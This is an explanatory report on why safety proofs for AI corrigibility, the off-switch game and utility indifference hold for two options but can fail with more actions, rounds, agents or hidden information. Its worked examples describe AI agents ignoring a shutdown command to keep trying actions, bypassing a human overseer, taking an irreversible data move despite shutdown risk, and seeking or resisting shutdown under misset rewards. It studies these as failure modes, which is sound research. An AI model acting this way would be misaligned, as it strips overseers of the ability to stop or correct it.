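# Why safety properties proven for two-option choices often fail with many actions

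## What a two-option proof is, and how a choice problem grows

Some AI safety researchers describe an artificial agent mathematically and try to prove that it will behave in a desirable way, such as letting people switch it off or reporting its forecasts honestly. Many of these proofs concern an agent with only two options, such as acting or waiting, or disabling a button or leaving it alone. Working systems choose among far more options, and a property that holds for two can fail when a third is added. The same difficulty arises in voting. Theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority rule works smoothly between two candidates but can give contradictory results among three.

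An option is anything an agent can choose at one moment, and the agent's menu is the set of options open to it then. A policy is a full rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet, possibly at random. Most of the proofs assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The slogan of the theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers can install an update now, with a 90 percent chance of a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a crash that costs 50. Or it can wait, for a sure gain of 3:

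- install now: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- wait: 1 × 3 = 3

The agent installs the update.

A safety property is an exact statement that, under stated assumptions, an agent will not cause a certain kind of harm or interfere with a certain safeguard. Researchers usually prove such properties in toy models, which are deliberately small formal models. Philosophers of science have not settled what toy models are for. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) describe them as "highly idealized and extremely simple" and argue that they give individual scientists understanding, which is a more modest aim than predicting what a real system will do.

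Much of the work concerns corrigibility. A corrigible agent does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements:

1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
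4. It must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

Requirements this broad are hard to fit into one theorem, so the same paper narrows the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. In the simplest version, the agent observes only whether the button was pressed between its two actions. Soares and colleagues also point out that it is easy to make a simple machine obey. Problems arise when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a successor that has no button.

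### Why theorists start with two

With two options there is only one comparison, and its result is the choice. No other comparison can conflict with it. Three options give three pairs to compare, ten give 45, and n give n(n − 1)/2, and the results of all these comparisons have to be consistent with one another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z always prefers x to z as well, then the choices from pairs determine the choice from any menu. This is the best argument for studying pairs. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities and probabilities meets the condition automatically, because it assigns one number to each option and ranks options by those numbers.

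Even then a safety proof can fail. If the server agent gains a third option, testing the update on a spare machine first, and that option is worth 6, the agent will choose it, even though installing at once still beats waiting by 4 to 3. Similarly, a proof that an agent would rather leave its shutdown button alone than disable it compares only those two options. If the agent can also persuade the programmers that nobody needs to press the button, the proof remains correct but no longer guarantees safety. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception on similar grounds, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

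### Five ways a problem can grow

A choice problem can grow by adding rounds as well as options. More rounds multiply the number of policies even if each round still has only two options. For example, an agent might choose between two options, see one of two signals, and then choose between two options again. It can face five situations (the opening one and the four combinations of first choice and signal), so it has 2⁵ = 32 policies. A proof about a single round doesn't cover how an early choice can affect a later one.

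A choice between two options becomes a choice among infinitely many if the agent can randomise or if its actions are continuous. An agent that can choose randomly between installing and waiting has a policy for every probability of installing from 0 to 1. This changes little for a plain expected-utility maximiser, since a mixture is worth between 3 and 4 and never beats the better option, but it can change a great deal for a theorem about all policies at once. Continuous actions, such as setting a dial, also cause trouble for proofs that rely on a smallest gap in value between unequal options. Any finite menu with unequal options has such a gap, but dial settings can differ in value by arbitrarily small amounts.

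The number of possible outcomes can also grow while the set of options stays the same. A forecast of rain or no rain needs only one number, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the weather can be rainy, snowy or dry, the forecaster has to give two numbers and can change one without changing the other.

Finally, a choice problem can grow by adding agents. Even if each member of a committee ranks the candidates consistently, the committee's majority votes can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the off-switch game, a human can overrule the machine, so the machine's best choice depends on how well the human decides.

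Several of these changes often occur together, which makes it easy to misidentify the one that caused a result to fail. If a result holds for two options in one round but fails for ten options in many rounds, the failure may be due entirely to the added rounds.

### Two candidates and three

Voting theory has a clear example of a two-option result that breaks down with more options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for deciding between two candidates that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both candidates alike. And if a candidate who is winning or tied gains a supporter, that candidate must then be the sole winner.

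Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives a short argument that is easy to follow with three voters. Suppose two of them prefer A, one prefers B, and the rule elects B. Since names do not matter, the rule must elect the less popular candidate in every two-to-one split. If one of A's supporters switches to B, B leads two to one, so the rule elects A. B has lost by gaining a vote, which breaks the last condition. A rule that declares a tie in two-to-one splits also fails, because B's new supporter should have broken the tie. The argument depends on there being only two candidates, because then a rule that names one winner and departs from the majority must elect the minority's candidate, and a voter who leaves A must switch to B.

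Adding a third candidate, C, can make majority preferences circular. For example, voter 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C, voter 2 ranks them B-C-A, and voter 3 ranks them C-A-B. A majority then prefers A to B (voters 1 and 3), B to C (voters 1 and 2), and C to A (voters 2 and 3). The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Each voter is consistent, and May's theorem still holds for each pair taken alone, but the pairwise results cannot be combined into a ranking of all three.

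If the committee votes on two candidates and then votes between the winner and the third, the candidate who enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. Arrow saw the same pattern in the proposals before Congress on federal aid to education, where the alternatives were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

Arrow's theorem is the general result that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair only by how people rank that pair, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Arrow wrote out the proof for exactly three alternatives, noting that a rule that cannot order three cannot order more. Safety proofs don't automatically extend to larger problems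 in this way, because they show that a desirable property holds, and a property that holds with few options may fail with more.

Different rules can also give the same result when there are only two options. Plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first places, which is the same as majority rule with two candidates but not with three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of an electorate in which 34 percent rank x-y-z, 33 percent y-z-x and 33 percent z-y-x. Plurality elects x, although 66 percent of the voters prefer both y and z to x. Two designs for an artificial agent could likewise agree on every pair of options tested and disagree the first time they are given more than two.

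Adding options can undermine honest voting as well as consistency. Under majority rule between two candidates, no voter gains by misreporting a preference. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more candidates can win, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that accepts all rankings, always names a single winner and doesn't let one voter dictate the result.

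### Where growth does no harm

Adding options does not always break a proof, so one has to check which steps in each proof relied on the problem being small. For example, majority cycles become possible with three candidates, but they are not common. Three voters can rank three candidates, without ties, in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, the share rises with more voters and more candidates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can lower it considerably.

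Some patterns of preference rule out cycles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa bear likes it as hot as possible and Mama bear as cold as possible, while Baby bear prefers warm to hot and hot to cold. Warm beats both hot and cold, and hot beats cold, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles never occur when an odd number of voters judge the options along one shared scale, each liking an option less the further it lies from a personal favourite. With an even number of voters, the group's preferences can again be inconsistent. Black's result therefore holds for any number of options but can fail when one voter is added.

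Arrow found a comparable boundary in economics. If people care only about their own share of a single good, a collective ranking that meets his conditions exists no matter how many ways the good can be divided. With two goods and no further restriction on people's tastes, no such ranking exists. The impossibility comes from what the outcomes contain, not from their number, since even the one-good case can have very many options.

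More agents can also strengthen a result. Condorcet considered jurors who each have the same better-than-even chance of independently reaching the right verdict. If each of three jurors is right two times in three, the majority is right in 20 cases out of 27, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If jurors are wrong more often than right, adding more of them moves that chance towards zero.

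Theorists can sometimes repair a result by adding assumptions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) keeps May's conditions and adds two main ones. First, adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate first must not make that candidate lose. Second, suppose a candidate would be the only winner without a certain rival, and beats that rival head to head. If the rival runs and loses, the candidate must still win. Any rule that meets all these conditions and two further technical ones must choose from the winners under Minimax, the method that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 8 and C beats A by 6, then A wins under Minimax. In the three-voter cycle, every candidate loses once by a single vote, so Minimax gives a three-way tie. The theorem covers elections with three candidates, and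 Holliday and Pacuit offer their conditions as a possible step towards a theorem for any number of candidates.

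## The off-switch game

An agent could leave its off switch alone because someone has adjusted its goals to make it do so, as in the shutdown-button research, or because it expects to do better that way. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the second possibility. Their model has one human and one robot. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It has a single action in mind, worth an amount U to the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

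- **Act** at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, for a result worth U, or switches the robot off, for a result worth 0.

The human knows U. The robot knows only how likely the various values are.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

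### Why deferring wins

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. In other words, it yields max(U, 0), the larger of the two numbers. The proof that deferring is best takes three steps:

1. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0.
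2. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0, where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs.
3. Hence E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative.

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. Its margin over acting is the average harm that the human prevents. In the hotel example, the booking has a 40 percent chance of being bad for Alice, and U averages −20 in those cases, so the margin is 8 (18 for deferring, 10 for acting).

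The result holds even for a confident robot, but the advantage of asking is smaller. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The proof assumes that asking has no drawbacks. If Alice's lost time and annoyance reduced the value of asking by more than 0.5, Rob would do better to book without asking.

The human's reply also has to depend on U. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring would give the robot a mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two. A robot that is already certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational.

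### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving such a young passenger an off switch to press would be reckless. To model milder unreliability they used a softmax human, who picks better options more often but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. The chance that this human allows an action worth U is

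1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β sets the amount of noise. As β approaches 0 the human becomes rational, and as β grows the replies approach coin flips. With β = 1, the human allows an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth 3 about 95 percent of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot should defer to such a human, for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring is optimal if and only if

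|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

For a positive mean μ, the proof compares deferring with acting, which is the best alternative. A mirror-image argument covers negative means, where the best alternative is switching off. Compared with acting, deferring loses U whenever the human refuses, so its advantage is the average of −U times the chance of refusal, 1/(1 + e^(U/β)). That chance equals e^(−U/2β) divided by e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/2β) gives, up to a positive constant, another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The remaining factor, −U divided by e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β), takes opposite values at U and −U. Deferring's advantage is therefore zero if the new centre is at 0, negative if it is above 0, and positive if it is below.

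For example, if a robot's belief about an action's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, its variance is 400, so the robot defers as long as β is at most 20. A human with β = 20 allows an action worth 20 only 73 percent of the time, but the robot still defers. If the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its original value, 5, the limit on β falls to a sixteenth, 1.25, so the robot tolerates much less human error.

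Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the softmax formula. They treated a human who errs with some probability as a rational human who, with that probability, wants the exact opposite. This substitution works because the human has only two replies, so the wrong reply is also the worst one. It fails with a third reply, because a person who errs may pick the second-best reply, while a person with reversed goals would pick the worst. Even without the substitution, deferring beats acting for the robot if the harm the human stops outweighs the benefit the human blocks by mistake.

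Neth applies this kind of comparison to the confident version of Rob, who thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Suppose Alice's answer misrepresents her real preference with a small probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking stops an average harm of 0.5 × (1 − ε) and blocks an average benefit of 40.5 × ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob books without asking. At any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot stops deferring. By the same arithmetic, the less confident Rob, with values between −40 and 60, keeps asking until Alice's answers are wrong about 31 percent of the time.

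Neth argues that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a slip only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the correct goal, but writing down the correct initial beliefs about human preferences looks equally hard. This is a good objection to any claim that uncertain agents are guaranteed to defer. It is weaker evidence about how often they would defer in practice, though Neth sees no reason to assume that failures would be rare.

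Neth's other objection is that an agent may not value learning at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a result that I. J. Good proved in a 1967 paper for any finite set of actions. Under Good's result, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that lack precise probabilities, can have reason to refuse free information. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable, so a capable agent might doubt that it will always conditionalize correctly. If it has any such doubt, there is some situation in which refusing information maximises its expected utility.

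Deferring also differs from learning, because a robot that defers has to accept the answer, while one that only listens can ignore it. If Alice's answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7 to the confident Rob. Listening is worth 40, because he would book regardless of her answer.

All these failures occur with a single proposed action. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives similar conditions for deference. The agent's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, and the agent must treat human interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective.

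### More actions, one round

Suppose the robot can take any of n actions, or propose one and wait for a yes or no. The theorem still holds if the game lasts one round and the human is rational. Proposing any given action is worth at least as much as taking it or switching off, by the same three steps as before. The best proposal is therefore at least as good as the best direct action. The number of actions makes no difference because the proof doesn't require comparing one action with another.

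However, having more actions to choose from can change what the robot proposes. Suppose one action is worth 4 for certain and another is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20. Acting alone, the robot takes the safe action, since the risky one is worth 0 on average. With a rational human to consult, it proposes the risky action, which is now worth 10 on average because the human will refuse it if it is worth −20. The theorem guarantees that the human gets a say, but the robot may propose riskier actions because it relies on the human to refuse bad ones. These proposals will do the most damage if the human is less reliable than the robot believes.

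A robot can also defer among many actions in a different model, from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). The human orders the robot to take a particular action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order rules out every set of weights under which another action would be better, so the ordered action is best under every remaining set, and therefore on average. If the human's orders are noisy, the best robot sometimes disobeys and achieves more value for her by doing so. In simulations with ten actions, a robot that learned the human's preferences from her orders obeyed less and less over time, until it followed only optimal orders.

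Milli and colleagues also describe a failure that needs a third action. A heating system might have a model in which a warmer room is either always better or always worse, depending on an unknown weight. If the only settings are low and high, either could be best, and the system can obey an order for either. If there is also a medium setting, no value of the weight makes it the single best choice, so a system that acts on its estimate of the weight will treat an order for medium as a human error and never follow it. With only two settings, nobody would notice this flaw in the system's model of what people could want. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked some features people cared about obeyed too little, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. They suggest giving robots the richer model, so that any errors are on the side of obedience.

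Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a designer who strengthens the robot's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. This makes the robot less useful, because it becomes worse at judging which action to propose. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness needed to produce a given incentive to defer grew with the number of actions.

### A hundred rounds

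Having many actions does cause trouble when the game also has many rounds. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists the single round among the assumptions that earlier researchers had relaxed. A simple example from that earlier research has two actions and 100 rounds. Each use of action a is worth −1 to the human and each use of action b is worth +1, but the robot knows neither value. In each round it can act, make a proposal, do nothing, or switch itself off for good. When the human says "off", the robot has to carry out the instruction itself, so it can ignore it.

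In the first round the robot proposes a, and the human says "off". The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. If this were the only round, it would lose nothing by switching off. But 99 rounds remain, and it has learned nothing about b. It can stay idle for the rest of this round, propose b in the next, and perhaps earn +1 in every round after that. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore stays on, even though a rational human has just told it to switch off.

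The failure occurs only when the game has both extra rounds and a second action. If the robot had 100 rounds but only action a, it would have no reason to stay on after the refusal, and if it had both actions but only one round, it would have no time to try b. More generally, the robot has a reason to ignore "off" as long as it can still propose something that might be worthwhile.

The problem arises partly because the human has only two replies, so "off" has to cover both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". A third reply, "wait", would separate these by meaning "don't take the proposed action, but stay on". A rational human who knows that b is worth +1 will say "wait" when the robot proposes a. If she says "off" instead, the robot can infer that none of its remaining actions is worth taking, so it gains nothing by staying on.

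The repair works for any number of actions, but the human now has to judge everything the robot might still do, as well as the proposal in front of her. Her mistakes also become more serious. Suppose the robot initially thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, and the human confuses "off" and "wait" one time in ten. After hearing "off", the robot still sees a 10 percent chance that b is good. With 99 rounds left and no penalty for asking, it stays on and keeps asking for the chance of about 90 good rounds.

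In the model of Milli and colleagues, the robot still obeys a rational human when there are many actions and many rounds. The human can order any action on the menu, so she never has to use one reply for two purposes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a related game in which the robot has four actions and the human has three replies. The paper treats the shutdown command as an "emergency stop" whose utility does not depend on the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, but its agent defers because of rewards it has learned, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

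### When the human has to choose from a long menu

So far the human has answered questions about one proposal at a time. An agent could instead hand over the whole menu and let the human choose. A rational human would pick the best option however long the menu was. A softmax human is less dependable. Agrawal and colleagues give the formula for k options with values v₁ to v_k: the human picks option i with probability

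e^(v_i/β) / (e^(v₁/β) + … + e^(v_k/β)).

The following application of this formula is original to this report. Suppose one option is worth 1, the other k − 1 options are worth 0, and 1/β = 3. The human then picks the good option with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1), where e³ is about 20.1.

| Options on the menu | Chance that the human picks the good one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.77 |
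| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.17 |

An agent that finds the good option 80 percent of the time earns 0.8 on average by choosing for itself. It should let the human choose when there are two options but choose for itself when there are ten. The switch comes at seven options, even though the human's noise and the agent's skill stay the same.

This happens because the softmax formula fixes the odds between any two options, whatever else is on the menu. The human is about 20 times as likely to pick the good option as any particular worthless one, but with 99 worthless options, the human is far more likely to pick one of those than the good one. To pick the good option 80 percent of the time from a menu of 100, the human would need 1/β to be about 6 instead of 3. The required 1/β grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so doubling it lets the human handle a menu many times as long.

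Asking the human a yes-or-no question avoids the problem. Suppose the worthless options are harmful instead, each worth −1. An agent that acts alone and is right 80 percent of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Now suppose it proposes its pick to the same noisy human, who can only allow it or switch the agent off. She allows a good pick about 95 percent of the time and a bad one about 5 percent, so the agent earns about 0.75, whether it chose from ten options or ten thousand. In this example, deference weakens as the human has to compare more options. Giving the agent more options does no harm as long as its accuracy holds up.

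### Are the extra options really different?

The fall from 0.95 to 0.17 could be an artefact of softmax, which treats near-copies as separate options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who has two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Softmax gives each route a 50 percent chance. If two more routes are added on the right, almost identical to the one already there, softmax cuts the chance of going left to 25 percent, although the person's real choice has hardly changed.

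Bobu and colleagues tested this in an online study with 80 participants, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. When people chose between one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A separate group of 37 people saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right, and 41 percent went left. Softmax predicted 23 percent for this group. Their alternative model, which gives an option less weight the more it resembles the other options, predicted 47.5 percent. The group's choices differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the alternative model's. The study was small and the task simple, but softmax clearly overestimated the effect of near-copies.

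The same correction applies to the menu of 100. If the 99 worthless options are near-copies of one another, a model that groups them reduces the menu to two options, and the human again finds the good one 95 percent of the time. If they fall into nine distinct groups, the chance is 69 percent, as on a menu of ten. If all 99 are distinct, it stays at 17 percent. The figure for a long menu can therefore be badly wrong unless someone has checked how many distinct options it contains.

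The general effect remains, though. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) explains that softmax choice results when people add a random error to each option's value and pick the highest total, provided the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. With more options, it is more likely that a bad one gets a large favourable error. Near-copies are different because a person who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others in the same way. *Modelling the expected probability of correct assignment under uncertainty* reaches a similar result without softmax. In its geometric model, a person who is unsure which product suits them best becomes less likely to find the right match as the number of products grows.

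### What the human cannot see

Deference can also fail when neither the human nor the robot has any new options. Garber and colleagues kept the original three moves for the AI and two replies for the human, but gave each side information that the other lacked. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained some code, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

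| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. So under the best policy the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

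If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI defers every time. This generalizes the original theorem, since the human need not know everything about the world. At the other extreme, if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information does not always move the AI towards deferring.

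The counterexample has three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI to ask every time. If she sees the full number, the AI should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. This raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, while always asking would yield 7/6. Her extra information allows a better division of labour, which happens to involve fewer questions.

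Two other remedies, giving the AI less information and letting it send the human a short message before it acts, can also make it defer less. In one construction, adding a single possible message takes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is again an optimal policy in which it always defers.

In these examples the AI bypasses the human only because doing so raises their shared payoff. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in a formal model may leave out part of what people care about. The policy that maximises that payoff can then be worse for people than one that keeps them in charge.

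*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf is about to collapse, which the human operator cannot see. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth −840 to her if the shelf is unsafe and 430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would approve it if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot expects that asking would not change her decision, it retrieves the item without asking and topples the stack.

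If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator would stop it, and the expected gain over never asking would be 96. Tong finds that repeated rounds can help here, because the operator can learn from past outcomes and the robot's past questions that a hazard is likely. In the 100-round example, however, the extra rounds gave the robot its reason to ignore the human.

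### Two agents and one human

Adding agents changes what deferring means, because one agent's decision to defer can give the human power over the combined result. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each choose between two actions or hand the choice to a human. Whether both defer depends on how rational they think the human is and which game they think they are playing. In some cases, an agent becomes more willing to defer as the human becomes less rational.

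Agrawal and colleagues studied when agents that would each defer alone also defer together. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The agents' beliefs follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and the manager is a softmax human with β = 1.

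By the threshold given earlier, an agent on its own defers as long as its mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent's mean is in this range, and on its own each expects 0.49 from deferring and 0.48 from acting. When both are present, however, the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from deferring, because deferring would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to do badly. The second agent reasons in the same way about the first.

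The problem does not arise if the values of the two actions add up. The manager's choice among four combinations (both campaigns, either one, or neither) then splits into two independent yes-or-no choices, because e^((x+y)/β) equals e^(x/β) times e^(y/β). Each agent faces the same comparison as it would alone, whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues proved that in this case, agents that would each defer alone also defer together, and the argument works for any number of agents.

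The problem would also disappear if the human were perfectly rational. Whatever the other agent does, deferring only adds to the combinations she can choose from, and she always picks the best one. The inequality from the original proof then applies to each agent in turn, so deferring is never worse than acting. The failure in the advertising example occurs only if the human is noisy and the values of the actions interact.

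Even a slight interaction between actions can stop an agent from deferring. Suppose taking both actions adds a fixed bonus of 0.15 to their separate values. An agent whose action is worth 0.4 on average would defer if it were alone. But if it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 on average, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking.

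## The shutdown button and utility indifference

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it expects to learn something from the human's answer. A designer may want an agent that leaves its off switch alone even when it has nothing to learn. One way to get this, called utility indifference, is to adjust the agent's goal so that it gains nothing by changing the chance of a shutdown.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up with a detonator if it misbehaves. An AI that wants to avoid being destroyed will try to control the detonator or the person before it defects. An AI that values its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection will probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

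### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest design gives the agent its normal goal unless the programmers press the shutdown button, in which case it gets a fixed reward c for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that if c is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press, and if c is too high, it will give up some reward to cause one.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The agent can cut that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but the effort lowers the value of its work to 9. Let c be the agent's payoff if the button is pressed. If c is 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and cutting the chance is worth 8.1. If c is 20, leaving it alone is worth 15 and raising the chance is worth 18.9. Leaving the button alone is best only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering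 lowers the value of the work by only 0.1, that range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

An agent that has an incentive to be shut down can be as dangerous as one that resists shutdown. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

Setting c to 10 would work here only while the work is worth 10. If good luck raised the work's value, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, and if a setback lowered it, the agent would have a reason to seek shutdown. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes matching the two rewards as a fix that works for a single moment.

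### The correction term

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts itself. Armstrong's version concerns an event that may or may not happen. It leaves the AI's utility u unchanged in worlds where the event does not happen, and changes it to

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

in worlds where it does. E₁ is the set of worlds that share a history up to the event and in which it happens, E₀ is the set with the same history in which it doesn't, and U is the average utility of a set. On average, the AI then does equally well either way. Armstrong preferred an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI cannot change.

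Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a button that people press, so the agent's first action can affect the chance of a press. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down properly. If the agent's first action is a, its adjusted utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if the programmers press it

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

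The first part of f(a) pays the agent what it could have expected without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to get from the shutdown goal. The average after a press is therefore E[U_S | press; a] + f(a), which equals E[U_N | no press; a]. That is also the average without a press. Since the two averages are equal, the chance of a press drops out, and the option is worth

E[U_N | no press; a].

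The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when the programmers press the button, because by then f(a) is a constant and the shutdown goal alone determines what the agent does next.

### A third option

The agent from the earlier example, which looks after a company's servers, can leave its shutdown button alone or disable it. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 if nobody presses it, and disabling it lowers the agent's utility by 1. With only these two options, the agent leaves the button alone.

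Suppose the agent now has a third option, which is to move all the company's data in one pass without keeping a copy. This is faster, so it is worth 12 if nobody interrupts, but a shutdown halfway through would destroy the data. That outcome is worth −1,000 under the shutdown goal.

| | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if the programmers press | Correction f | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
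| **Leave the button alone** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Disable the button** | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Move the data without a copy** | 12 | −1,000 | 1,012 | 12 |

The agent moves the data, even if a press is almost certain. The compensation grows as the result of a press gets worse, so it cancels the loss completely. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the agent takes any gain in normal utility, however small, no matter how much this harms the shutdown goal.

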